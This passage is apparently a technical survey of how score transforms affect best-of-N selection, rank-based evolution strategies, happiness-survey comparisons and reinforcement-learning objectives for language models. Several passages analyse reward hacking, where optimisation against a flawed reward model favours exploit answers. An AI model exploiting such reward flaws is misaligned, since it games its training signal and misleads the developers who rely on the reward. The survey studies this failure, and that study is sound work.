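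According to Gui and colleagues, Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the normalised scores is and uses the estimate to decide how far to trust high scores. It has the practical advantage of needing no answers with known true values. But a nonlinear transform that preserves the ranking can still change the estimated tail, and with it the selection rule. Gui and colleagues lacked the data to compare the method directly with their own.

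Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute that best-of-N is inferior. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards. Doubling every score changes this error but not which answer best-of-N picks. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two answers differently, which doesn't change under any strictly increasing transform of the scores. They also judge the final answers by win rate, or how often an answer beats a fresh one from the base model. They prove that, by these standards, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and the chi-squared method can be much worse.

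Even by these standards, too large an N leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block therefore add a different penalty. It applies only to the part of an answer's new probability that exceeds a fixed multiple of its old one. They prove that their method stays optimal and does not get worse as N grows. A strict version would allow no answer to become more than, say, ten times as likely as before. In the three-answer example, exploits could then make up at most 1% of the results.

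The two sides disagree mainly about whether the size of V matters or only its order. If an exploit in the three-answer example had a true value of −1,000 instead of −1, the win rate at N = 38 would still be 91%, because an exploit loses to nearly every other answer in either case. But the average true value would drop from 0.91 to about −36. Win rate is a sensible standard if people can only say which of two answers they prefer. If some answers cause serious harm, though, win rate doesn't measure how serious the harm is. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small error in pairwise comparisons does not guarantee a high average true reward.

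## Evolution strategies that use only ranks

Unlike best-of-N, which selects from a fixed distribution of answers, an evolution strategy selects repeatedly and moves the distribution a little each time. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced these methods in the 1960s and 1970s for problems where people can score a candidate but have no formula for improving it. A candidate might be a list of numbers that describes an aircraft part or a neural network.

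A simple version starts from a centre θ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N candidates around the centre. Candidate i is θ + σε_i, where ε_i is normally distributed noise and σ sets how widely the search spreads.
2. Score each candidate with U.
3. Give each candidate a weight w_i, with higher weights for better scores.
4. Move the centre by α times the sum of all w_i ε_i, where α is the learning rate.

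If each weight is the raw score divided by N, the centre moves, on average, in the direction that raises the mean score fastest. The search then depends on the sizes of the scores, and one extreme score can determine a step.

### Replacing scores with rank weights

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, avoid this with fitness shaping, which replaces the scores with a fixed list of weights. The candidate with the k-th highest score gets the weight

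w_k = max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln k) / Σⱼ max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln j) − 1/N,

where j runs from 1 to N. The first term is zero for the lower half of the candidates. Subtracting 1/N makes the weights sum to zero, so the centre moves away from poor candidates as well as towards good ones. In the experience of Wierstra and colleagues, the exact formula was not crucial as long as the weights followed the ranks.

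Suppose four candidates on a line score 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, and the centre is at 0. The table also shows each candidate's z-score, which is its score minus the mean score, divided by the standard deviation.

| Score | Position | Share of the total score | z-score | Rank weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.1% | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3% | −0.58 | 0.02 |
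| 1,000 | −1 | 99.4% | 1.73 | 0.48 |

With σ and α both equal to 1, raw scores move the centre by −249, far beyond any candidate. If the top score were 4 instead of 1,000, the move would be only −0.125. Rank weights move the centre by −0.46 in both cases. They still give the top candidate the most weight, but the size of its lead doesn't affect the move.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea from ranks in a sample to quantiles of the whole distribution. The paper minimises a score, but the method works the same way for maximisation, which is described here. Each candidate gets a weight w(u), where u is its quantile under the current distribution and w never falls as u rises. For example, w could be 1 for the top half and 0 for the rest. Tied candidates each get the average weight over the quantiles they cover. The method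 then shifts the distribution in the direction that raises the average weight most for a given KL divergence, and recalculates the quantiles.

A program estimates u from N samples as (r + ½)/N, where r is the number of samples that score lower. For four samples without ties, the estimates are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

Earlier researchers had derived such updates from the mean score, then added ranks as a heuristic to make them more stable. Ollivier and colleagues proved that, as N grows, the rank-based update approaches the update for the quantile-based objective rather than the one for the mean score. If w gives weight only to the top half, for example, the median score never falls in an idealised version with infinitely small steps. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extended this guarantee, which does not cover the mean score,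 to any step size up to 1.

### The same search path for U and f(U)

The two-line proof for picking the best option covers only the end of a completed search. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-Based Step-Size Adaptive Randomized Search* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) proves that a rank-based evolution strategy follows the same path on U and on f(U) for the whole search, if both runs use the same starting point and random numbers.

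1. Both runs start with the same centre and the same σ, so they draw the same candidates.
2. Since f is strictly increasing, both runs rank these candidates in the same order.
3. The update uses only this order, so both runs move to the same new centre and the same new σ.
4. The next round therefore also starts from the same position, and so on for every later round.

The two runs are identical after every round, so they remain equivalent if stopped early. If the true objective V rises and then falls during the search, it peaks in the same round under U and f(U). The transform can change between rounds, because the program never compares scores from different rounds.

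Unlike updates based on ranks, updates based on raw scores depend even on the score's units. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes each step 1,000 times longer unless someone reduces the learning rate α. Using z-scores removes the effect of multiplying by a positive constant or adding any constant, but not the effect of a nonlinear transform.

In *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*, Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026) show how a nonlinear transform can change where a search settles. They compare an ordinary evolution strategy, which maximises the mean of the score U around the centre, with a method that in effect maximises the mean of e^(βU), where β controls the transform and is not a KL penalty. Their test function has its best point at the bottom of a sharp, curved valley, with a flatter, slightly worse region nearby. As σ grows, the ordinary strategy's target shifts towards the flat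 region, while the exponential version's target with β = 1 stays near the best point. U and e^U rank every point in the same order, so a rank-based search would follow the same path for either.

### When scores are random

If a candidate's score varies between tries, a search that uses only ranks can favour candidates with lower means. Suppose candidate A always scores 1, while candidate B scores 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. B has a mean of 10, but A ranks higher in 90% of single comparisons.

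Now let the distribution contain equal shares of A and B, and let the weight be 1 for the top half of results and 0 for the rest. B's payments of 100 make up the top 5% of results, and A's payments fill the other 45% of the top half. A therefore gets an average weight of 0.9 and B gets 0.1, so the search moves towards A. A's median result is 1 and B's is 0, so this move raises the median and lowers the mean.

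A different weight function can reverse the outcome. If only the top 5% of results receive weight, all of it goes to B. In general, a rule of this kind favours B when it rewards less than the top 10% of results, and A when it rewards more. Neither rule accounts for the size of B's prize. If the prize were 5 instead of 100, B's mean would be only 0.5, but each rule would still favour the same option.

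Ollivier and colleagues show that, in a rank-based search, luck acts like another feature of the candidate, one that the search cannot control. Luck therefore still affects the weights even with unlimited candidates.

Trying each candidate several times and ranking the averages helps. B beats A 52% of the time with seven tries each, and 96% of the time with 30. But averaging requires more evaluations and makes the search depend on the scale again. Taking the square root of every payment before averaging gives A and B the same mean of 1. Invariance then holds only for a transform of the final averages, not of the individual payments.

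Whether the mean is the right objective depends on what the score measures. B is clearly better if the payments are money for a charity that will make the choice thousands of times, but A is better if a payment of 100 is a measurement error.

### Training a language model on quantiles

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. It trains a model to imitate best-of-N and uses the score only through F(x), the quantile of answer x under the base model, so the objective is the same for U and f(U).

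Amini and colleagues train the model to minimise the KL divergence from its own distribution to that of best-of-N. They also derive a simpler lower bound on this objective:

(N − 1) × the average of ln F(x) − the KL divergence from the base model.

Dividing by N − 1 gives the usual reward minus a KL penalty, with ln F in place of U and β = 1/(N − 1). When N is close to 1, the penalty is large and the model barely changes. As N grows, the model concentrates on the highest-ranked answers.

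The logarithm of F varies little among the top answers. It is about −0.05 for an answer at quantile 0.95 and about −0.001 for one at 0.999, however far apart their scores are. But N − 1 multiplies this gap, so a large N still favours the very top answers. If ties are negligible and each individual answer is rare, the model that maximises the bound matches best-of-N, so it produces exploits just as often.

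Nobody can calculate F exactly for a large language model, because that would require scoring every possible answer. Amini and colleagues estimate an answer's F by drawing other answers from the base model and finding the fraction that score lower. This estimate is imprecise for the highest-scoring answers. With 100 comparison answers, any answer that beats all of them gets an estimated F of 1, whether its true quantile is 0.995 or 0.99999.

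In a test on writing positive film reviews, variational best-of-N produced half of the fine-tuning methods' best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Ordinary best-of-N did even better. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, so the test doesn't show whether readers would prefer the reviews.

### Ranks and z-scores in recent work

Most recent evolution strategies for large language models use z-scores rather than ranks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per round. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result, one 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. They chose z-scores to keep the scale of rewards consistent across rounds and tasks. To keep the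 algorithm simple, they left out the rank transformation that OpenAI's 2017 evolution strategy used, but suggested that adding it might improve results.

Later work has mostly kept this choice:

- *EA4LLM* (2025) supports either z-scores or weights that rise in a straight line with rank, from −1 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best.
- *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) analyses the z-score update and describes 30 candidates as typical.
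- *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that z-scores gave consistently higher training rewards than scores without normalisation.
- LOO-ROLL, a method from *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), instead uses the other candidates as a baseline for each score. A baseline of this kind can cancel a constant added to every score, but it doesn't remove the effect of multiplying the scores.

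Z-scores also limit the influence of an outlier. Among N candidates, no z-score can exceed √(N − 1), so the best of 30 gets at most 5.4. Dividing by N gives a weight of 0.18, close to the 0.17 that the formula of Wierstra and colleagues gives the best of 30. The two methods differ mainly in the other 29 weights. An extreme outlier makes the other z-scores almost equal, so they give the search very little information in that round, whereas rank weights still separate the better candidates.

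Z-scores have the advantage of preserving the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example, they would favour B over A on average, because B has the higher mean. *HumorGen* (2026) describes training a language model to write jokes by reinforcement learning. Its developers initially kept z-scores because ranks discard how strongly judges prefer one joke to another. They also tested rank weights, because a few very high ratings had pulled the typical joke's z-score down to −0.48.

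With only two candidates, z-scores contain no more information than ranks, because the better candidate always gets 1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. Cho and Han (2026) found in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that z-scores can make training with two candidates fail when each answer is simply right or wrong. Without normalisation, the same method improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of tasks. A likely reason is that with z-scores, a lead of one correct answer, which may be luck, moves the model as far as a lead of twenty. Linear rank weights would have the same problem.

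Qiu and colleagues also report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the evolution strategy optimising a whole distribution of models, which they argue is harder to exploit than a single model, rather than to the normalisation. An exploit that works for only a few candidates adds little to the average, but averaging gives no protection against an exploit that works for nearly all of them.

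### When an exploit ranks first

Rank weights stop an extreme score from controlling the search, and they make the score's units irrelevant. They can't correct a ranking that puts a bad candidate first. In the example with four candidates, the centre moves towards the one that scored 1,000 even if its score is misleading.

The three-answer example shows both effects. Suppose information-geometric optimisation can adjust the shares of ordinary answers, good answers and exploits freely, and w rewards the top half. At first, good answers and exploits together make up only about a tenth of the distribution, so both get the full weight and grow at the same rate. Once the two groups together exceed half, the good answers get only the weight left over after the exploits, so the exploits grow faster. The average true value V peaks at about 0.86, when exploits make up 3.5% of answers, and then falls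 to −1, when only exploits remain.

If the search follows the mean score instead, V peaks at the same values as under soft best-of-N, 0.11 with U and 0.76 with f(U), and also ends at −1. Rank weights therefore allow a much better result here without anyone having to choose a transform, but someone still has to stop the search in time. The result also depends on the choice of w. If w rewarded only the top 0.1% of answers, all of the weight would go to exploits at the start, and V would fall from the first step.

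## Comparing groups by average happiness

Economists use surveys to study whether people in one country are happier than people in another, or whether a housing policy made families happier. They usually compare averages, so a strictly increasing transform of the scores can change which group has the higher average. Economists disagree about how much happiness research this undermines.

### How answers become numbers

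The General Social Survey, which has covered the United States since 1972, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The simplest way to average the answers is to code them as 3, 2 and 1. This assumes the two steps between the answers are the same size, but the survey doesn't measure either step. Longer scales have the same problem. As Fabian et al. (2024) explain, a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

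Another method treats happiness as a continuous quantity U and each answer as a range of U. People answer "pretty happy" if U is above one cut-off and "very happy" if it is above a second. The researcher sets the cut-offs at 0 and 1 and assumes that U is normally distributed within each group. The group's answers then determine its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Φ(−μ/σ) = the share who answer "not too happy"

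Φ((1 − μ)/σ) = the share who answer "not too happy" or "pretty happy",

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The two methods can disagree. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, give an example in which 55% of each group are "not too happy". In the first group 20% are "very happy", against 15% in the second, and everyone else is "pretty happy". The first group has the higher average under any increasing coding of the three answers. But its fitted normal distribution has the lower mean, −0.18 against −0.14. The extra "very happy" answers imply a wider spread, and since more than half of each group is below 0, a wider spread lowers the mean.

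### When all increasing transforms agree

First-order stochastic dominance applies to groups as it does to gambles. Group A dominates group B if, for every happiness threshold, the share of A above it is at least as large as the share of B, and for some threshold it is larger. A's score is then at least as high as B's at every quantile, and higher at some. If A has the higher average and all the averages are finite, A's average stays higher under every strictly increasing f exactly when A dominates B.

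1. Suppose A dominates B. Let q_A(u) and q_B(u) be the two groups' scores at quantile u. Since q_A(u) ≥ q_B(u), f(q_A(u)) ≥ f(q_B(u)) as well. A group's average of f(U) is the average of f(q(u)) over all quantiles, so A's average is higher.
2. Suppose A does not dominate B. Then there is a threshold t that a larger share of B exceeds. Let f(U) = εU for scores up to t and εU + 1 for scores above it, where ε is a small positive number. This f is strictly increasing, and its average is ε times the group's mean plus the group's share above t. If ε is small enough, B's larger share above t outweighs A's higher mean, so B has the higher average.

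Two normal distributions with different standard deviations never satisfy this condition, because the one with the wider spread has more very high scores and more very low ones. The estimated standard deviations of two groups are almost never exactly equal. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) therefore argues that the standard method cannot establish which group has the higher average happiness.

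The condition is even stricter for a researcher who doesn't assume a normal distribution. With three possible answers, A is certain to dominate only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Otherwise, A's middle answers might all come from people near the bottom of the middle range, and B's from people near the top.

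### Two groups with different spreads

Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in group A, and mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.5 in group B. A has the higher mean, but both groups have a score of 1.4 at about the 66th percentile, and B's score is higher at every percentile above that. 7.1% of B scores above 3, compared with 2.3% of A.

Now replace U by e^U. The mean of e^(cU) for a normal distribution is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), so with c = 1 the means are about 4.48 for A and 6.86 for B. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where B has more people. It doesn't have to be this strong to reverse the order. The two means are equal when

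c = 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²) = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32,

and B leads for any larger c.

This transform reverses the order because the group with the higher mean has the smaller spread. If A had the larger spread instead, e^(cU) would only increase its lead. In that case, −e^(−cU) reverses the order when c is positive and large enough. It is also strictly increasing, but stretches the bottom of the scale. For example, if the two standard deviations are swapped and c = 1, the means are −1.13 for A and −0.74 for B. So a right-skewed distribution of happiness, with a long upper tail, can reverse the order in the first case, and a left-skewed one can reverse it in the second.

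### Nine findings about happiness

In an appendix to the published paper, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine prominent findings. In all nine, ranking the groups from the survey answers required an assumption about how happiness was distributed. They then assumed that happiness was normally distributed on some scale and looked for exponential transforms that changed the findings. In the table, a positive c stands for e^(cU) and a negative c for −e^(cU). The unit of U differs between surveys, so the values of c are only roughly comparable.

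| Topic | Finding if happiness is normal | Effect of the transform |
|---|---|---|
| National income (Easterlin paradox) | Average happiness in the US falls slightly as income rises | Reverses at c = −0.68 |
| Age | Happiness is U-shaped over life in most of 12 European countries | The shape changes in several countries at c = 1.33 or −1.33 |
| Unemployment and inflation | A point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation | The two do equal harm at c = 0.375 |
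| Countries | Mexico ranks first of 59 | Nigeria ranks first at c = 1.72 and last at c = −1.72 |
| Moving to Opportunity | Families who moved with a voucher are happier | Reverses at c = 1.33 |
| Marriage | Married people are happier than those who never married | Reverses at c = 0.32 for men and −2.69 for women |
| Children | Married people who live with children are less happy | Reverses at c = −0.74 for men and −0.64 for women |
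| Women in the US | Women's happiness has fallen relative to men's | Not significant at c = −0.35; reverses at c = −4.7 |
| Disability | People are less happy in years when they are disabled | Reverses at c = 1.41 |

Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment that offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in poor areas. One group could use the vouchers only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. Among families who moved with these vouchers, 17.4% of participants were "not too happy", against 28.8% in the comparison group, and 26.2% were "very happy", against 24.2%. The fitted means are 0.60 for the movers and 0.44 for the comparison group, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.79, which the appendix labels as variances. Because the comparison group has the wider spread, a right-skewed transform can give it the higher average. The interpretation would then be that moving made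 most people happier, but some very happy people lost something they valued in their old neighbourhood.

The Easterlin paradox is the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness does not seem to rise as the country grows richer. In the American data from 1973 to 2006, both the average and the spread of happiness fell as income rose, so a left-skewed transform reverses the trend. Bond and Lang needed c = −2.25 to make the reversed trend statistically significant at the 5% level.

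Bond and Lang could reverse or eliminate nearly all the findings using log-normal distributions no more skewed than the distribution of wealth in the United States. The exceptions were the findings that disabled people are less happy and that married women are happier than unmarried women. They add that the choice of transform can express a value judgement, because a left-skewed transform gives more weight to changes among the unhappiest people.

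### How extreme the transforms are

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that transforming a scale also makes an assumption about how people answer surveys. On a scale from 0 to 10, coding each answer r as e^r makes the step from 9 to 10 about 8,100 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. They find it hard to believe that people use the scale this way. They also dispute the comparison with wealth. Extra income seems to add less happiness as people get richer, so happiness should be less right-skewed than income, and may even be left-skewed.

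Kaiser and Vendrik cite two experiments. In one, 361 people placed five labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average positions were 0.09, 0.20, 0.47, 0.67 and 0.87, so the labels were roughly evenly spaced except that "very bad" and "bad" were close together. In the other, Dutch respondents reported their happiness both on a slider and on a ten-point scale. Each step on the ten-point scale was between 0.4 and 1.8 times as large as the one before, apart from the lowest steps, which few people used. They conclude that transforms of a ten- or eleven-point scale with c above 1 or below −1 are implausible. Scales with only three answers may be less evenly spaced.

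They also give a test for whether recoding the answers can reverse a result. Let h₁ < h₂ < … < h_R be the numbers that a researcher assigns to the R possible answers. The average is h₁ plus, for each step from h_k to h_(k+1), the size of the step times the share of people who answer above k. If all these shares are at least as high in one group as in the other, and some are higher, its average is higher under every increasing coding. If one share is lower and another is higher, a researcher can put either group ahead by making a step where that group's share is higher large enough. The condition for a result that no recoding can reverse is first-order stochastic dominance again, applied to the answers instead of to the happiness behind them.

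In Moving to Opportunity, a larger share of voucher families than of comparison families answered above "not too happy" (82.6% against 71.2%), and a larger share answered "very happy", so no recoding of the answers can put the comparison group ahead. Bond and Lang's reversal instead depends on differences between people who gave the same answer. The fitted distributions cross at 1.20, inside the "very happy" range, and the survey doesn't measure who is happier within that range. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative, but Bond and Lang point out that the transformed distribution fits the answers just as well as the normal one.

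The Easterlin paradox fails even the test on answers. As American incomes rose, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people. The trend in the average reverses if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik match the answers to a ten-point life-satisfaction scale and estimate that the first step is about 1.6 times as large as the second, so they accept that a reversal may be plausible. But no coding makes the reversed trend statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

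### Which results survive

Kaiser and Vendrik then analysed 557,999 answers from 1984 to 2015 to a German survey that asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They compared each person's answers across years and controlled for other circumstances. No recoding could reverse the finding that people are more satisfied when they have higher incomes, are married or are not unemployed. Reversing the harm from disability required an implausible c of 2.53. The small benefit from having children reversed at c = 0.13, but it wasn't statistically significant even before recoding.

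With Bond and Lang's method, all five results could reverse, because it allows people who give the same answer to differ in happiness. But after Kaiser and Vendrik adjusted for the different units, every reversal needed a c above 1, and the lowest was 1.17, for marriage.

Comparisons of how much different things matter are much less reliable. If all the steps on the scale are equal, the German data imply that a household with an average income would need about €146,000 more to offset the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction. If each step is about 1.5 times as large as the one before, the figure is €93,000. If each step is smaller than the one before by the same factor, it is €274,000. Unemployment lowers satisfaction under all three codings, but the range is too wide to be much use to a government setting compensation.

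In newer experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2025, revised June 2026) found that many people used response scales in a linear or nearly linear way and that extreme departures were rare. They measure departures from linearity by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between adjacent answers by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. On an eleven-point scale, a transform with c = 0.4, the value behind the range for unemployment, scores 0.34, and one with c = 1 scores 0.63.

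Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 25% of the results could change sign under a plausible transform, and about 60% could under some increasing transform. The risk was much lower for precise estimates and for studies that used natural experiments. Among estimates significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% remained significant at the 5% level under any increasing transform. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile even under plausible transforms. As in the German data, the relative effects of unemployment and income varied widely.

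Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested whether differences between people who give the same answer matter, by asking about life satisfaction on both a discrete and a continuous scale. The two scales gave nearly identical regression results, which suggests that the problem is usually small. A continuous scale with fixed ends still can't distinguish between people at the top. Kaiser and Lepinteur also describe a proposal by Liu and Netzer to use response times. People tend to answer faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers, so their speed helps show where they are within an answer's range.

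### Medians and other quantiles

Unlike the ranking by mean, the ranking of groups by median stays the same under any strictly increasing transform f. If half of a group scores below m, then half scores below f(m) after the transform, so the median of f(U) is f of the median of U. In the two-group example, the medians are 1 for A and 0.8 for B. After exponentiation they are 2.72 and 2.23, so A still has the higher median, although its mean is now lower. The same argument holds for any other quantile.

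Different quantiles can still favour different groups. At the 90th percentile, B leads by 2.72 to 2.28, and exponentiation preserves that lead too. Someone who compares medians therefore avoids choosing a scale but must choose to judge groups by the middle of their distributions. If the unhappiest tenth of a group became far more unhappy, its median would not change.

When a survey question has few possible answers, groups often have the same median. In Moving to Opportunity, the median answer is "pretty happy" in both groups. Fitting normal distributions to the answers gives the voucher families a higher median. Applying the same increasing transform to both distributions cannot reverse this ranking, but the ranking depends on the assumption that some common scale makes happiness normally distributed in both groups.

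Comparing medians also requires both groups to use the scale in the same way, because the order of the medians is guaranteed only when the same f applies to both. Given a normal distribution, Bond and Lang rejected this assumption in every case where they could test it. In British data, for example, people seemed to choose the highest answer at a lower level of happiness in years when they were disabled.

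## Training on right-or-wrong rewards across many questions

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The program might compare a solution's final number with an answer key, or run code against tests. The reward U is 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. For each question, let p be the probability that the program accepts the model's answer. Training raises some average over thousands of questions. Applying a nonlinear transform to each p before averaging can therefore reverse which of two models has the higher average, as it can with groups and happiness.

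Rescaling the rewards themselves changes little. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, every strictly increasing f is affine and can be written as f(U) = aU + b, where a = f(1) − f(0) and b = f(0). It therefore doesn't change how models rank by average reward. With raw rewards, developers can offset a by adjusting the learning rate and, if there is a KL penalty, its coefficient β. GRPO, a popular method described below, uses z-scores, which cancel both a and b, as Hou (2026) notes in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*.

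### Three training methods as transforms of p

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods maximise the average of h(p) over all questions, where p is the probability of answering a question correctly and h is an increasing function that differs between methods. The function f, by contrast, transforms the score of a single answer.

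In each method, a program picks a question, samples N answers, checks them and gives each answer y a weight Z. It then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction of the average of Z∇ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability of the answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This makes answers with positive weights more likely. The methods differ only in how they set Z.

The simplest form of **REINFORCE** (Ronald Williams, 1992) sets Z = U. The model produces y with probability π(y), and ∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so the average step is the sum of ∇π(y) over all accepted answers. That sum is ∇p, so h(p) = p.

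**Rejection sampling** averages over only the accepted answers. This divides the step by the accepted share, which gives ∇p/p = ∇ln p. The result is exact if the program samples until it has a fixed number of accepted answers. If it samples a fixed N answers per question and skips questions with no accepted answer, h only approaches ln p, up to a constant, as N grows.

**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, sets Z to the z-score of each reward among the N answers. For large N, dividing by the standard deviation in this way produces the arcsine of the square root of p:

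1. The rewards for a question have mean p and variance p(1 − p), so Z = (U − p)/√(p(1 − p)).
2. Subtracting p doesn't change the average step. The probabilities of all answers always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ln π(y) is zero.
3. The average step is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).
4. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p) is h′(p)∇p, so h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function with this derivative is h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

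The derivative h′(p) is the weight that training gives to a small increase in p.

| Method | h(p) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 1.01 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the overall size of these weights, so only the ratios within a row matter. With the logarithm, a gain on a question at p = 0.01 counts 50 times as much as an equal gain at p = 0.5. With GRPO it counts five times as much, and so does an equal gain on a question the model already answers correctly 99% of the time.

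The weights are much smaller in practice because N is small. With eight answers to a question at p = 0.01, the checker rejects all eight 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. The average weight is then about 7.7 for rejection sampling and 2.6 for GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that at p = 0.05, GRPO's step with a group of eight is 54% of its step with a large group, and that reaching 95% takes 69 answers. Using measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Dr. GRPO, a variant, restores h(p) = p by leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

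### When the choice of h matters

Davis and Recht argue that h is unnecessary in two cases. If there is only one question, the model with the highest p also has the highest h(p), because h is increasing. If a model can represent any pattern of answers, the best model has p = 1 on every question, which maximises every term of the average for any increasing h. They therefore see no reason to prefer any other h to h(p) = p, although h can affect the course of training and its effects across many questions are hard to predict.

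Neither case applies if questions must share limited capacity. Suppose a model divides its capacity between two questions, and its success rate on each is proportional to the share that question receives. With all the capacity, its success rate would be 80% on the easy question or 20% on the hard one. The table shows the best division for each h. The last column gives the average pass@16, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, or 1 − (1 − p)^k if the checker makes no mistakes.

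| h(p) | Capacity for the easy question | Easy p | Hard p | Average p | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 100% | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 arcsin √p | 94% | 75% | 1.2% | 38% | 59% |
| ln p | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 91% |

The logarithm gives the worst result for someone who asks once and the best for someone who can ask 16 times and recognise a correct answer. With three or more attempts, it already beats h(p) = p. The best h therefore depends on what people want from the model as well as on how it learns.

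Even without competition between questions, the choice of h affects the finished model if training stops before the hard questions catch up. Suppose each question has its own parameter, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and training takes very small steps with very large groups. All three methods then move p towards 1, but at different speeds. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 8.1 times as long as raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 under REINFORCE, 3.7 times as long under GRPO and 1.8 times as long with the logarithm.

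### Choosing h for repeated attempts

Some researchers choose h to match how people will use the model. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) maximise pass@k directly for a chosen k, so h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k and the weight is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at p = 0.01 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time is already almost certain to get it right at least once in eight attempts.

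When Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on mathematics problems, changing the training target from k = 1 to k = 8 lowered its single-attempt score from 22.2% to 20.7% and raised its pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the single-attempt score fell from 51.2% to 48.6% and pass@16 rose from 56.8% to 61.9%. Both targets increase with p on every question, but training on them produced different models.

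*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that methods which adjust the weights by hand implicitly maximise some function of p. It also shows that a designer can start from the desired function and derive the weights.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, choose the logarithm on purpose. Their method, MaxRL, rests on the series

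ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, raising ln p is equivalent to raising a weighted sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Averaging over the accepted answers among N samples keeps the first N terms, and the weight on the gradient of p becomes (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which never exceeds N. A larger N only makes the estimate of the same objective more precise under REINFORCE, while under MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to ln p.

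They tested MaxRL in four settings:

- **Image classification.** The reward was 1 for the right label. REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting success rate, while MaxRL with enough samples closely matched standard supervised training, which maximises ln p exactly.
- **Mazes.** A small model trained on a million different mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts at each. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat RLOO, a lower-variance version of REINFORCE, with 128.
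- **School mathematics.** A model with 360 million parameters practised on the same problems up to 50 times. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30.
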